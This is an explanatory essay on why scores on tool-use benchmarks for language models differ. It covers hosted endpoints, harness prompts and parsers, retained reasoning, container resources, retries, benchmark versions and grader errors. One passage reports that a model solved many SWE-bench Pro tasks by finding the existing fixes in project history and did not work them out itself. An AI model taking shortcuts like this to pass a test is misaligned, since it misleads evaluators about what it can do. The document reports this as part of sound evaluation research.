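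The refusals are well established, because Ollama refused the same models on all three of Tang and Zheng's tasks. The success rates are much less certain. In the main test, Tang and Zheng ran nine small local models and one cloud model eight times each, and the other two tasks had four and six runs per model. In the main test, 85% of the smallest Qwen model's turns contained valid calls, but the average over its eight runs was only 34%, because one run repeated the same kind of valid call for 41 turns while the other seven failed within a turn or two. A clear pattern in an earlier three-run pilot disappeared when they did eight runs.

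They also tried constrained decoding, which made all nine local models produce a valid call in a single-step test. In longer tasks, it forced the models to call a tool on every turn, so the weaker ones could not stop. One reached 869 turns before the researchers ended the run. They tested one version of Ollama and only two models on vLLM and SGLang, and other versions may have different defaults. They did not test hosted APIs.

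### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

To measure what a hosted endpoint does to a model, a tester can compare it with a *reference deployment*, a copy of an open-weight model that the tester runs with known settings. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) applies this method to 103 endpoints serving six models. For each model, the company runs the official weights at the recommended precision and gives the reference and every endpoint the same three tests:

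- BFCL-500, with 500 tool-calling tasks, three times
- HLE-250, with 250 difficult academic questions, ten times
- AA-LCR-25, with 25 questions about long documents, 25 times

It expresses each result as a percentage of the reference's score and averages the three percentages with equal weight. An endpoint that matches the reference scores 100. Between October 8 and November 4, 2026, 79 endpoints were statistically in line with their reference and 24 were below it. All 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were in line, but 10 of the 26 for GLM-5.3 were below.

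Tool-call handling was one of the main causes. For example, two of the five endpoints for Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs and similar arguments as numbers when the tools required text. They scored 49.9% and 50.7% on BFCL-500, compared with 59.1% for the reference, but were within two points of the reference on the other two tests. One GLM-5.3 endpoint dropped some arguments, and another corrupted argument names. In the first version of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published in August, some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on BFCL-500, compared with 37% for the reference.

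Such a loss looks much smaller in the overall index. An endpoint that scores 49.9% where the reference scores 59.1% keeps 84.4% of the reference's tool-calling score. If it matches the reference on the other two tests, the composite is

(84.4 + 100 + 100) ÷ 3 = 94.8.

This endpoint passes almost a sixth fewer tool-calling tasks than the reference, but its composite of about 95 makes the loss look minor. A low composite can also mislead. One GLM-5.3 endpoint limited output to 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on the academic questions, against 63.6% for the reference. That score alone would reduce the composite to about 71, even if the endpoint's tool calls were perfect. The BFCL-500 result is therefore a better first check than the composite when choosing an endpoint for tool use.

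Other endpoints cut off long requests or ended replies too early. Some also produced fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same setting. Two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints produced about 30% fewer and scored around 48.5% on the academic questions, against 55.4% for the reference. Artificial Analysis found no cause for one endpoint.

Endpoints with 4-bit weights, which many users blame for bad results, often scored about as well as higher-precision references. All three 4-bit endpoints for GLM-5.3 Flash scored between 97.2 and 104.2, statistically in line with the 8-bit reference, and a 4-bit endpoint for Muse Spark Open matched its 16-bit reference. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, also reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, saw no measurable effect of quantization alone on tool calls and more often traced problems to parsers. These results do not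 prove that 4-bit weights are harmless, because there were only a few such endpoints and the index's margin of error, about four points on average, could hide a small loss.

The reference must also be set up correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the engine, precision and parser used for each reference, and notes that the Muse Spark Open reference runs with a fix to its tool-call parser. An incorrect parser could have lowered the reference's score and made faulty endpoints look normal. Publishing these settings lets others check for such mistakes.

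### Comparing providers and routers

Epoch AI compared providers by running several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, four times with each provider. It did not use a reference deployment of its own. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst.

Some of that gap came from requests that never produced a complete answer. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as wrong, so a provider with rate limits lost points even if its copy of the model worked perfectly. This is a fair way to judge providers but not models, and Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it publishes a model's score. Other providers returned empty replies or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. OpenRouter did not pass the reasoning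 setting correctly to Amazon, and gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch AI also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than older models such as Qwen3, so scores from a model's first weeks deserve extra caution.

Epoch AI compared providers of GLM-4.6 on τ-bench's retail tasks. Each provider served the model as both the support agent and the customer, so a faulty endpoint could spoil the customer's messages as well as the agent's tool calls, and the final score doesn't distinguish between the two. OpenRouter's tests on τ²-Bench's airline tasks avoid this problem by always using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the customer.

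For requests with tools, the router OpenRouter now reassesses providers about every five minutes, using their speed, rate of invalid calls and benchmark scores, and tries the worst ones last. This helped customers by reducing the share of faulty tool calls, which Oliva reports fell from about 8% to nearly 1% for GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. But a tester who names only the model may reach different providers on different days, or even within one benchmark run. Restricting the request to one provider avoids this.

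### How call errors compound

Even a low rate of invalid calls can make many long tasks fail. Suppose each call is valid with probability p, failures are independent, and one invalid call ends the task. The chance that all n calls are valid is then pⁿ. In a 20-call task, 99% validity per call limits the success rate to 82%, and 97% limits it to 54%. At 92%, roughly the rate for GLM-4.7 and GLM-5 before OpenRouter changed its routing, the limit would be 19%.

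Actual benchmark scores usually change less than this. The same routing change reduced gpt-oss-120b's rate of faulty calls from 5.6% to 3.5%. Under the formula, that would raise the ceiling for a 20-call task from 32% to 49%, but the model's score on OpenRouter's airline test rose only from 53% to 55%. The two increases are not directly comparable, because OpenRouter measured the faulty calls in customers' traffic rather than on the test, and the test's tasks may need fewer than 20 calls. Many harnesses also return an error message after an invalid call, so the model can try again.

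Failures also often cluster. If an endpoint turns booking IDs into numbers, the model may fail every task that needs a booking ID and pass the rest. Errors clustered this way spoil fewer tasks than the same number spread evenly. To see how much invalid calls lower scores on a particular benchmark, a tester can count in the transcripts how often the model recovered from an invalid call and still completed the task.

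## Fixing the harness, the prompt and the computing resources

After choosing a model and an endpoint, a tester still has to choose the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the first message), the tool descriptions, the API and the reasoning setting. The tester also sets limits on turns and tokens and decides how to treat failed requests. Two competent testers can make different choices and get scores more than 20 points apart for the same model.

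Some of the best evidence of how a harness can change a score comes from tests that are not tool-use benchmarks in the narrow sense. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair bugs in real software, and in Terminal-Bench they complete technical tasks on a command line. Models use tools in both, but most of the difficulty is in the programming. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, and the model can use only the games' own controls. The harness may have a larger or smaller effect on a test like τ-bench.

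### Prompts, parsers and turn limits

Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, measured how a new prompt affected scores on a benchmark of tool use in the narrow sense. The benchmark's 93 main tasks are questions about the environment in Spain and Portugal, such as which of two provinces is better suited to storing carbon dioxide underground. The model has 16 mapping and data tools, and it must pass every check to pass a task. When the researchers replaced the harness's default system prompt with a newer one, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 25.8% to 48.4%, or 21 more tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 30.1% to 41.9%.

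Each of these scores comes from a single run. Haiku's gain is probably too large to be due to chance, because the standard deviation between repeated runs of other models was at most 4.3 points. The ranking of the two models is less certain. Haiku overtook Gemini with the new prompt, but Gemini averaged 48.0% over three other runs with that prompt, almost the same as Haiku's score.

Diaz-Ireland and colleagues used the new prompt for all nine models on their leaderboard, so different wording can't explain the gaps between models, though one prompt may still suit some models better than others. Wording seems to matter less on question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, and the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within the noise for a 198-question test.

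The harness may also have its own parser for models that write tool calls as text. Gemma-3-27B scored 5.7% when it put its calls in a kind of code block that the GeoNatureAgent parser did not recognize, and 15.8% after the researchers extended the parser. They suspect a similar mismatch with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 30.1% despite passing 85% of the individual checks, but they have not corrected it. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 60.8% on the same tasks, so the final scores alone would make the newer version look half as good.

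Limits on turns and cost can also change how models rank. Ten additional tasks mostly involve comparing land cover between Portuguese districts. The benchmark's comparison tool does not cover the Portuguese data, so the model has to look up each district separately, which takes more turns. With these limits, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 67% of the comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4 passed none in 18 attempts. When the researchers ignored the limits, Gemini's score stayed the same and Claude's rose to 83%.

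They describe most of these failures as models running out of turns. The cost limit may also have caused some of Claude's failures, since Claude cost about 13 cents per task on the main set and the default limit there was 10 cents. A tester can separate the two causes by recording which limit ended each task.

The harness also controls what information the model can access. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, another test of software repair. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved, the model had found the existing fix instead of working out its own. After Cursor hid the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Tool-use benchmarks that allow web search carry the same risk if their tasks and answers are online.

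### Keeping or discarding earlier reasoning

MiniMax (2025) reported that its model M2 scored 87 on τ²-Bench when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and 64 when it discarded that reasoning. Epoch AI attributes this 23-point difference more broadly to MiniMax's choice of API.

Reasoning models write private notes before they call a tool. The model retains nothing between API requests, so each request normally includes the conversation so far. If the harness leaves out the notes, the model still receives its earlier calls and their results, but it has to work out again why it made those calls and what it planned to do next.

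MiniMax blames the Chat Completions API, which has no standard way to send reasoning back. Switching to another API, such as Anthropic's, does not necessarily solve the problem, because many applications leave out earlier reasoning even when the API accepts it. MiniMax's own version of Chat Completions now returns the reasoning in an extra field, which helps only if the harness includes that field in the next request. A tester should therefore check that the second or third request of a task contains the earlier reasoning.

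The effect varied widely between benchmarks. Keeping the reasoning raised M2's score by 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and by 7.8 on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was only 2.2 points, similar to the improvement of up to 3% that OpenAI has reported on that benchmark for its Responses API. MiniMax did not say how many runs it based its figures on, and it used them to recommend its own API, so the exact sizes of the gains need independent confirmation.

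OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same problem in the benchmark's official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move in a game. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI wrote a harness that kept the reasoning and used *compaction*, which summarizes old parts of a conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change, so the contribution of each is unknown.

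ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, now tests some models both ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting the history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

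| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Scores varied by 45 points across reasoning settings with the Standard harness, but by only about three with the adapter. Because ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, even that three-point difference may be due to chance. The effect of reasoning settings in one harness may therefore be a poor guide to their effect in another. The adapter also cost less at every setting.

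The successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows a similar gap, scoring 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Memory and time limits

In tests where the model runs programs, computing resources also affect the score. Anthropic noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes the experiment that followed.

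Each Terminal-Bench task runs in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own share of processor time and memory. The software that manages containers has separate settings for the resources it guarantees and the limit at which it shuts the container down. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of resources for each task. Anthropic had used that amount for both settings, so even a brief rise in memory use could end a task. The official leaderboard's provider allowed containers to exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

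Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The success rate was 6 points higher without a limit than with strict enforcement. Two different effects contributed to the results:

| Change in the limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From the recommended amount to three times as much | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No change beyond noise |
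| From three times as much to no limit | Fell by another 1.6 points | Rose by almost 4 points |

Increasing resources up to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The success rate barely changed because the model would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Increasing resources beyond that level made the tasks easier. The success rate rose by almost 4 points, of which avoided crashes would explain only 1.6 even if they had all become successes. The rest must come from tasks that had not crashed before.

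One task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows how this happens. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of standard data-analysis packages. This works when the container has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container shuts down during the installation, before the AI model has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which needs much less memory. A strict limit therefore favors AI models that use few resources, while a loose one favors those that make good use of large resources. Both are reasonable to test, but scores obtained under the two limits are not interchangeable.

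Anthropic recommends publishing both the guaranteed amount of computing resources and the shutdown limit, and setting them far enough apart to prevent crashes without raising scores. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount met that condition. The benchmark's maintainers used the same method to set the resources for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which allows eight hours per task.

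The effect is smaller on less demanding tests. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised Anthropic's scores by 1.54 points. The effect is probably even smaller on τ-bench, because it uses only a small mock database. Benchmarks that start dozens of real MCP servers are more sensitive to memory limits, because a server that runs out of memory can make a correct tool call fail.

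Under a fixed time limit, a model served from a slow endpoint completes fewer steps, which can lower its score. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when it is busy, but it has not measured this formally. GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 68.3% to 75.3% with four-hour limits and corrected tasks, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an online summary of the results. Those figures do not separate the effect of the longer limit from that of the corrections.

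Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. That threshold is sensible for differences in computing resources but far too small for comparing tool-use scores from different harnesses, because a new prompt or missing reasoning can move a score by more than 20 points.

### Retries and service errors

Some requests fail for reasons outside the model, such as a rate limit or a lost connection. The tester can retry the request, count the task as failed or leave the task out of the score. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, 58 end in such an error, and it passes 565 of the other 942. Its score is 56.5% if the errors count as failures and 60.0% if the tester leaves them out.

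The better figure depends on which tasks hit errors. Rate limits often affect tasks regardless of difficulty, and then 60.0% is the better estimate of what the model would have scored without errors. But in Anthropic's experiment, the tasks that crashed were mostly ones the model would have failed anyway. Excluding these hard tasks would have made the model look better than it was.

Retrying avoids this choice when the cause is temporary. The harness should resend only the failed request, or reset the task completely before starting again, since the model may already have cancelled an order or changed a file. It should not retry after a bad tool call or a wrong answer, because that would give the model a second attempt and the result would no longer be comparable to an ordinary success rate.

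Retries are unlikely to fix errors caused by a setting. The remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are mostly refusals and replies that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded that limit, and the maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer replies. Its score might rise if they turned it on.

Organizations handle persistent errors differently. If timeouts at one reasoning setting persist despite retries, ARC Prize publishes no score for that setting and explains why. OpenAI left out 23 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure difficulties. The missing problems are 4.6% of the test, so a score on all 500 could fall anywhere within a range 4.6 percentage points wide. Readers can calculate such a range for any benchmark if the tester publishes the number of unresolved errors.

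### One common harness or the best one for each model

Replacing the whole harness can change many of these settings at once. Epoch AI reports that SWE-bench Verified scores differ between harnesses by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone who compares models therefore has to decide whether to run them all in one harness or each in the harness that suits it best.

When models run in the same harness, a gap between their scores can't come from one having a better prompt or more tools. A simple open-source harness such as mini-SWE-agent is also easy for others to rerun, and it prevents developers from fitting the harness to the test, which can raise scores without improving the model. For example, The Decoder reports that on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness written by hand and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

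But identical conditions do not suit every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning between steps and runs them that way in its products, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings ensures a fair comparison. OpenAI has the stronger case if the aim is to learn what its models can do. Keeping reasoning and summarizing old messages are general features with no strategy for any particular game, and they raised GPT-6 Astra's scores on games that are not public. That a handwritten harness failed on an unfamiliar game is therefore little evidence against these features.

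Testing a model in a model-specific harness measures the model together with software that brings out its abilities. Epoch AI considers leading products such as Claude Code necessary for finding out what the best models can do. The results are also closer to what customers get. However, a developer that spends more time on its harness can gain an advantage unrelated to the model. Products like Claude Code are also updated often, so someone who repeats the test later may be using different software under the same name.

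It can also be hard to say which harness is best. LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* compares Claude Code with Pi, an open-source alternative. With the same model, Pi was ahead by 4.6 points on a benchmark of short biology tasks, and Claude Code was ahead by 4.8 points on one with long tasks. If a tester tries several harnesses and publishes only the highest score, some of that harness's advantage may be luck. To avoid this, the tester can choose a harness using practice tasks and then run the benchmark once with that harness.

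Comparisons are most misleading when they mix the two approaches. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, without naming the harness beside either score. The July score comes from the Standard harness and the September score from the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the improvement is still very large but is 55 points instead of 92.

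Terminal-Bench avoids this confusion by listing each score with both the model and the agent software that ran it. Readers can compare models that used the same agent, or agents that used the same model. The common harness is better for tracking a product line over several versions, provided the tester has checked that it keeps each model's reasoning and can read its tool calls. A company choosing a model for its own software should test the candidates in that software, because neither kind of leaderboard score reflects the company's prompts and tools.

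## Checking which version of the benchmark was run

Two testers who use the same model, endpoint and harness can still get different scores if the benchmark changed between their runs. Maintainers add tasks, correct answer keys, rewrite graders and change the weights of a composite score, often without changing the benchmark's name. A benchmark that relies on outside services, such as a search engine, can change even if its maintainers do nothing.

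How a tester should treat an old score depends on what changed in the benchmark. Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work, now shows this in its three-part version number. A new first number means that the model's working conditions changed, such as the tasks, prompts, tools or computing resources, so testers have to run every model again. A new second number means that only the grading changed, so testers can regrade the saved runs. A new third number means that only matters such as documentation changed, so old scores remain valid. With most other benchmarks, testers have to work out for themselves what to do with old scores.

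| What changed | What the old score needs |
|---|---|
| Tasks, or instructions to the model or simulated user | A new run |
| Answer key or grader | New grading of the saved transcripts |
| Weights of a composite score | A new calculation from the sub-scores |
| Live websites, outside tools or hosted models | A new run, though nobody can restore the old conditions |

### BFCL from v1 to v4

Gorilla, the project at the University of California, Berkeley that maintains BFCL, has announced four versions.

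| Version | Announced | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | February 2024 | Single requests selected by experts |
| v2 | August 2024 | "Live" requests contributed by companies |
| v3 | September 2024 | Multi-turn conversations |
| v4 | July 2025 | Web search, memory and sensitivity to format |

The benchmark also changed between these announcements. The notes for its first stable release, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.0)* (2024), list corrected answers, a better way of comparing decimal numbers and a temperature of 0.001 for every model. The release that introduced v2, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.1)* (2024), moved the tool descriptions and formatting instructions into the system prompt, which changed the input to some models.

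A larger revision followed the announcement of v3. *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard Updates (v1.2)* (2025) lists seven rounds of repairs to the live and multi-turn questions and two changes to how the grader scores multi-turn conversations. One correction changed "reigion" to "region" in an answer key, because the misspelling could cause a model to fail for spelling the word correctly. In the same release, the maintainers replaced the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o with the November one, so GPT-4o scores from before and after the release may come from different snapshots and different versions of the test.

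A "BFCL v3" score from September 2024 and one from January 2025 therefore come from different tests. Software labels don't help much in identifying the version. Gorilla's release 1.2 contains BFCL v3, and BFCL's instructions, which already cover v4's web-search tests, still use output file names that begin with "BFCL_v3". EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, a guide to running the older version, uses the same October 2025 package as the v4 guide. A v3 score produced that way probably reflects corrections the maintainers made after v3 came out.

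Counting the questions doesn't reliably identify the version either. *How should we calculate the overall accuracy for V2-Live dataset?* (Huanzhi Mao, 2024) describes a live part with 2,251 questions. In 875 of them, no available function fitted the request, and another 41 tested whether the model would call a function that did fit. The live categories in EvalScope's current list still add up to 2,251, but the two categories just described now contain 884 and 16 questions. The exact package version and a hash of the question and answer files identify the test much better than its label.

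Old versions also stay in use. *ParaTool* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports results on BFCL v2 about a year after v4 came out. That is reasonable for a paper that compares several methods on one fixed test, but its scores don't belong in a table with v4 scores.

### The same answers under different weights

The qwen-plus sample run in EvalScope's v4 guide shows how much a composite score can change even if every answer and every grade stays the same.

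In v3, the overall score was the plain average of the original single requests, the live ones and the multi-turn conversations. EvalScope's sample output for v3 fits this rule, since group scores of 87.5%, 85% and 38.3% give the overall 70.3% that it prints. Applied to the sub-scores from the v4 run, the rule gives

(85 + 85 + 37.5) ÷ 3 = 69.2.

The v4 formula also counts hallucination (95%) and agentic tasks (35.8%), and gives

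(0.1 × 85) + (0.1 × 85) + (0.1 × 95) + (0.3 × 37.5) + (0.4 × 35.8) = 52.1.

The model's score falls 17 points from v3 to v4, even though its answers are the same. The two sets of single-turn requests made up two thirds of the v3 score but make up a fifth of the v4 score. This lowers the score because, as Patil and colleagues found, leading models are very good at single-turn calls but still have trouble with memory and long tasks.

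Testers who skip part of the benchmark create further versions of the number. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) confirms the v4 weights and explains that the agentic part is the average of web search and memory. A tester who leaves out web search, and follows BFCL's rule that skipped categories count as zero, can't report more than 80% for any model. *ImproveAnyTask* instead removes web search from the formula and divides the remaining sum by 0.8. Qwen-plus scored 55% on web search and 16.7% on memory, so the possible overall scores are:

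| Rule | Overall score |
|---|---|
| v3 average | 69.2% |
| v4, all parts | 52.1% |
| v4, web search skipped and counted as zero | 41.1% |
| v4, web search skipped and the other weights rescaled | 51.4% |

Rescaling gives nearly the same result as the full test here only because the model's web-search score happened to be close to its average on the rest of the test. *ImproveAnyTask* rightly warns that its figure is not comparable to the official one.

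*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) avoids the problem by publishing no overall v4 score, because it skips web search and memory. It does report its own averages, over nine columns in one table and four in others. Its group scores also show how the weights can hide a large loss in one group. One fine-tuned model lost 57 points on the original single requests, which alone would lower the overall score by 19 points in v3 but only 5.7 in v4.

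Mao, a BFCL maintainer, explained that the overall score for v2's live part weighted every question equally. This greatly helped models whose output the grader couldn't read, because so many of those questions called for no function. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that a model trained to write mathematical proofs got about 6% of the calls right on the live questions that grade a call, but scored 95% on the live questions where it should make none. Weighting every live question equally would give this model a score of about 41%. In v4, the maintainers moved the questions that need no call into the hallucination part, where they can't raise the live score. They still contribute up to 10 points to the overall score of a model that never calls anything.

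### Corrected tasks in the τ-bench line

The first τ-bench had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Victor Barres, one of the developers, dates τ²-Bench to June 10, 2025 and τ³-Bench to March 18, 2026. Barres and colleagues released τ³-Bench as version 1.0.0 of the same software and now mark the original τ-bench code as outdated. τ³-Bench adds voice conversations and a banking domain in which the model must search documents. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026), a copy packaged for a tool that runs benchmarks, contains 375 tasks in four domains.

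The corrections matter more than the additions when comparing scores, because the corrected tasks keep their old names. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a Princeton University leaderboard page, 24 of the original 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Princeton also publishes separate scores for the other 26 tasks.

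These faults can lower scores considerably, but agents can still pass some of the faulty tasks. One agent in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* passed 83.1% of the 26 sound tasks, and if it had failed all the faulty ones, it would have scored only 43% on the full set. But an agent in *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, original)* scored 58.8% on all 50 tasks, so it must have passed some faulty tasks, because the sound ones make up only 52% of that set. A task with an ambiguous description can still have a correct answer, and a model can pass a task with a wrong answer key by making the same mistake. Converting a score on the original set to one on the clean set therefore requires the results for each task. The clean set may also be easier or harder than the tasks it leaves out would have been after repair.

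τ³-Bench repairs tasks instead of dropping them. According to τ³-bench's documentation, the more than 75 fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, changed impossible constraints and added missing fallback behavior. The documentation places them in the airline, retail and banking domains, while the announcement by Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, names airline, retail and telecom. A tester who needs to know whether a particular task changed should therefore compare the task files.

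The fixes draw on an analysis in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) of where failed runs first departed from successful ones. The analysis separated actions that change something, such as cancelling an order, from those that only look something up. Each additional departure in an action that changes something cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and up to 96% on the retail tasks. This is expected, because the benchmark compares databases at the end. For the same reason, one wrong cancellation in the answer key is enough to fail a model that did everything correctly.

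If a fix only removes an incorrect expected action, a tester can regrade old transcripts. Clarified instructions require a new run, because the simulated customer reads them and will behave differently. Testers may also miss the fixes. For example, EvalScope's *tau2 bench* guide still tells users to install version 0.2.0, which predates all of the τ³ corrections.

### When graders and people disagree

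To find out how often graders are wrong, Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts read 496 complete runs from four benchmarks and decide whether the model had done what the user wanted. The experts spent 89 hours, about 11 minutes per run, and settled disagreements among themselves before comparing their verdicts with the official grader's. The verdicts differed on 92 runs, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Model tested | Runs reviewed | Disagreements | Share |
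|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Some graders had the wrong answer. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the model correctly answered $708. It also made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. The grader failed it because its answer did not contain "1628", a total that includes the flights the customer was cancelling. (Vaghasiya and colleagues list this under retail, although it is clearly an airline task.)

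Other graders also compared details that didn't matter to the task. In a sample of 50 multi-turn BFCL conversations, the official grader failed 25 and labeled 20 of those as a mismatch between the final state and the expected one. In some of the 20, the model had left out a required action. In others, it had finished the task, but the result differed from the reference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. The label doesn't distinguish these cases, so a tester has to read the transcript.

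A grader can also be too lenient. In another τ²-Bench task, the customer wanted to return two orders, and the model transferred the customer to a human without trying to return anything. The goal state was an unchanged database, so the model passed. The experts counted this as a grading error. The task's designers may have had a reason to expect no return, which would make the pass more defensible, but a model that had completely misunderstood the request would also have passed.

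When a language model is the judge, the scoring criteria can change between runs. LiveMCPBench's default scorer has a model write a new list of key points for each task on every run, and uses the human-written steps only if that fails. Two runs with identical actions can therefore be scored against different requirements, which is partly why scores varied so much over repeated runs. The default judge, `gpt-4.1-mini`, is also weaker than the one the LiveMCPBench paper recommends.

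MCP-Atlas grades only the final answer, so a model can pass by recalling or guessing a fact instead of getting it from the tools. Bandi and colleagues record which tools the model chose and what errors it made, but those records don't affect whether it passes.

Grading errors can lower or raise a score, so an error rate of 18.5% does not mean that scores are 18.5 points too low. In the τ²-Bench runs, the grader failed eight successful runs and passed three unsuccessful ones. Correcting all eleven errors would add a net five successes out of 112 runs, raising the score by 4.5 points. Vaghasiya and colleagues give this breakdown only for τ²-Bench, so the net effect on the other three scores is unknown. This effect may also differ between models, because a grader that fails runs over punctuation lowers the scores only of models that punctuate differently from the reference.

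The audit is good evidence that these graders make frequent mistakes, but the exact rates are less certain. It tested one model on each benchmark, and the 200 BFCL runs cover a small part of about 5,100 questions. Vaghasiya and colleagues also use the results to promote their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which checks the final state with code and uses a language model only to judge matters such as tone and policy. The model can't overrule a failed check. Experts agreed with Tool-Veritas on 401 of 420 runs, and its grader was stricter than the experts on the other 19. The design seems sensible, but an independent audit would be more convincing because a benchmark's creators know its tasks well.

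### What repairs did to Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench provides the best evidence of how scores change after a benchmark is repaired. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re used automated checks and a language-model judge to look for faults in version 2.0, and found them in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some instructions required too much, some graders checked too little, and some tasks had broken when outside software changed. They published the repaired set as version 2.1 and compared 19 agents' results on both versions.

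Scores rose by up to 12 points. The order of the agents changed much less, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958. This measure compares two rankings, and a value of 1 means that they are identical. For n agents without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) ÷ (n³ − n).

With 19 agents, a rank correlation of 0.958 means the squared changes in rank add up to about 48. The sum would be at most 19 if no agent had moved more than one place, so at least one agent moved two or more. The repair thus left the strong agents near the top and the weak ones near the bottom, but it could easily have changed which of two neighboring agents ranked higher. The high correlation therefore offers little reassurance to someone using the old version to choose between the agents in third and fourth place.

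The faults also wasted money. Of the tokens spent on attempts at the changed tasks that failed under version 2.0, 28.8% went into work that is considered solvable under version 2.1. After the repair, some agents solved more tasks and used their tokens more efficiently, while others became less efficient. Comparisons of cost per solved task can therefore change along with the scores.

The harness remained important after the tasks were repaired. When Buchanan and colleagues switched OpenAI models from the Codex harness to Terminus 2 on version 2.1, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, which suggests that the models had mostly run out of time.

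In version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight more tasks, fixed 19 and changed the computing resources. Of the removed tasks, two had become too easy, two caused models to refuse, two had solutions on the public internet, and two had quality or compatibility problems that the maintainers could not resolve. They call a task too easy when every current model in every major family solves it five times out of five.

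Removing tasks from a benchmark can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a model that solves 33 of them scores 50%. If the version had kept the two easy tasks and the model solved both, it would score 51.5% (35 of 68). Removing two tasks that the model always refuses would instead raise its score, from 48.5% (33 of 68) to 50%. These shifts are small compared with those from a new harness, but they are about as large as many gaps between adjacent models on a leaderboard.

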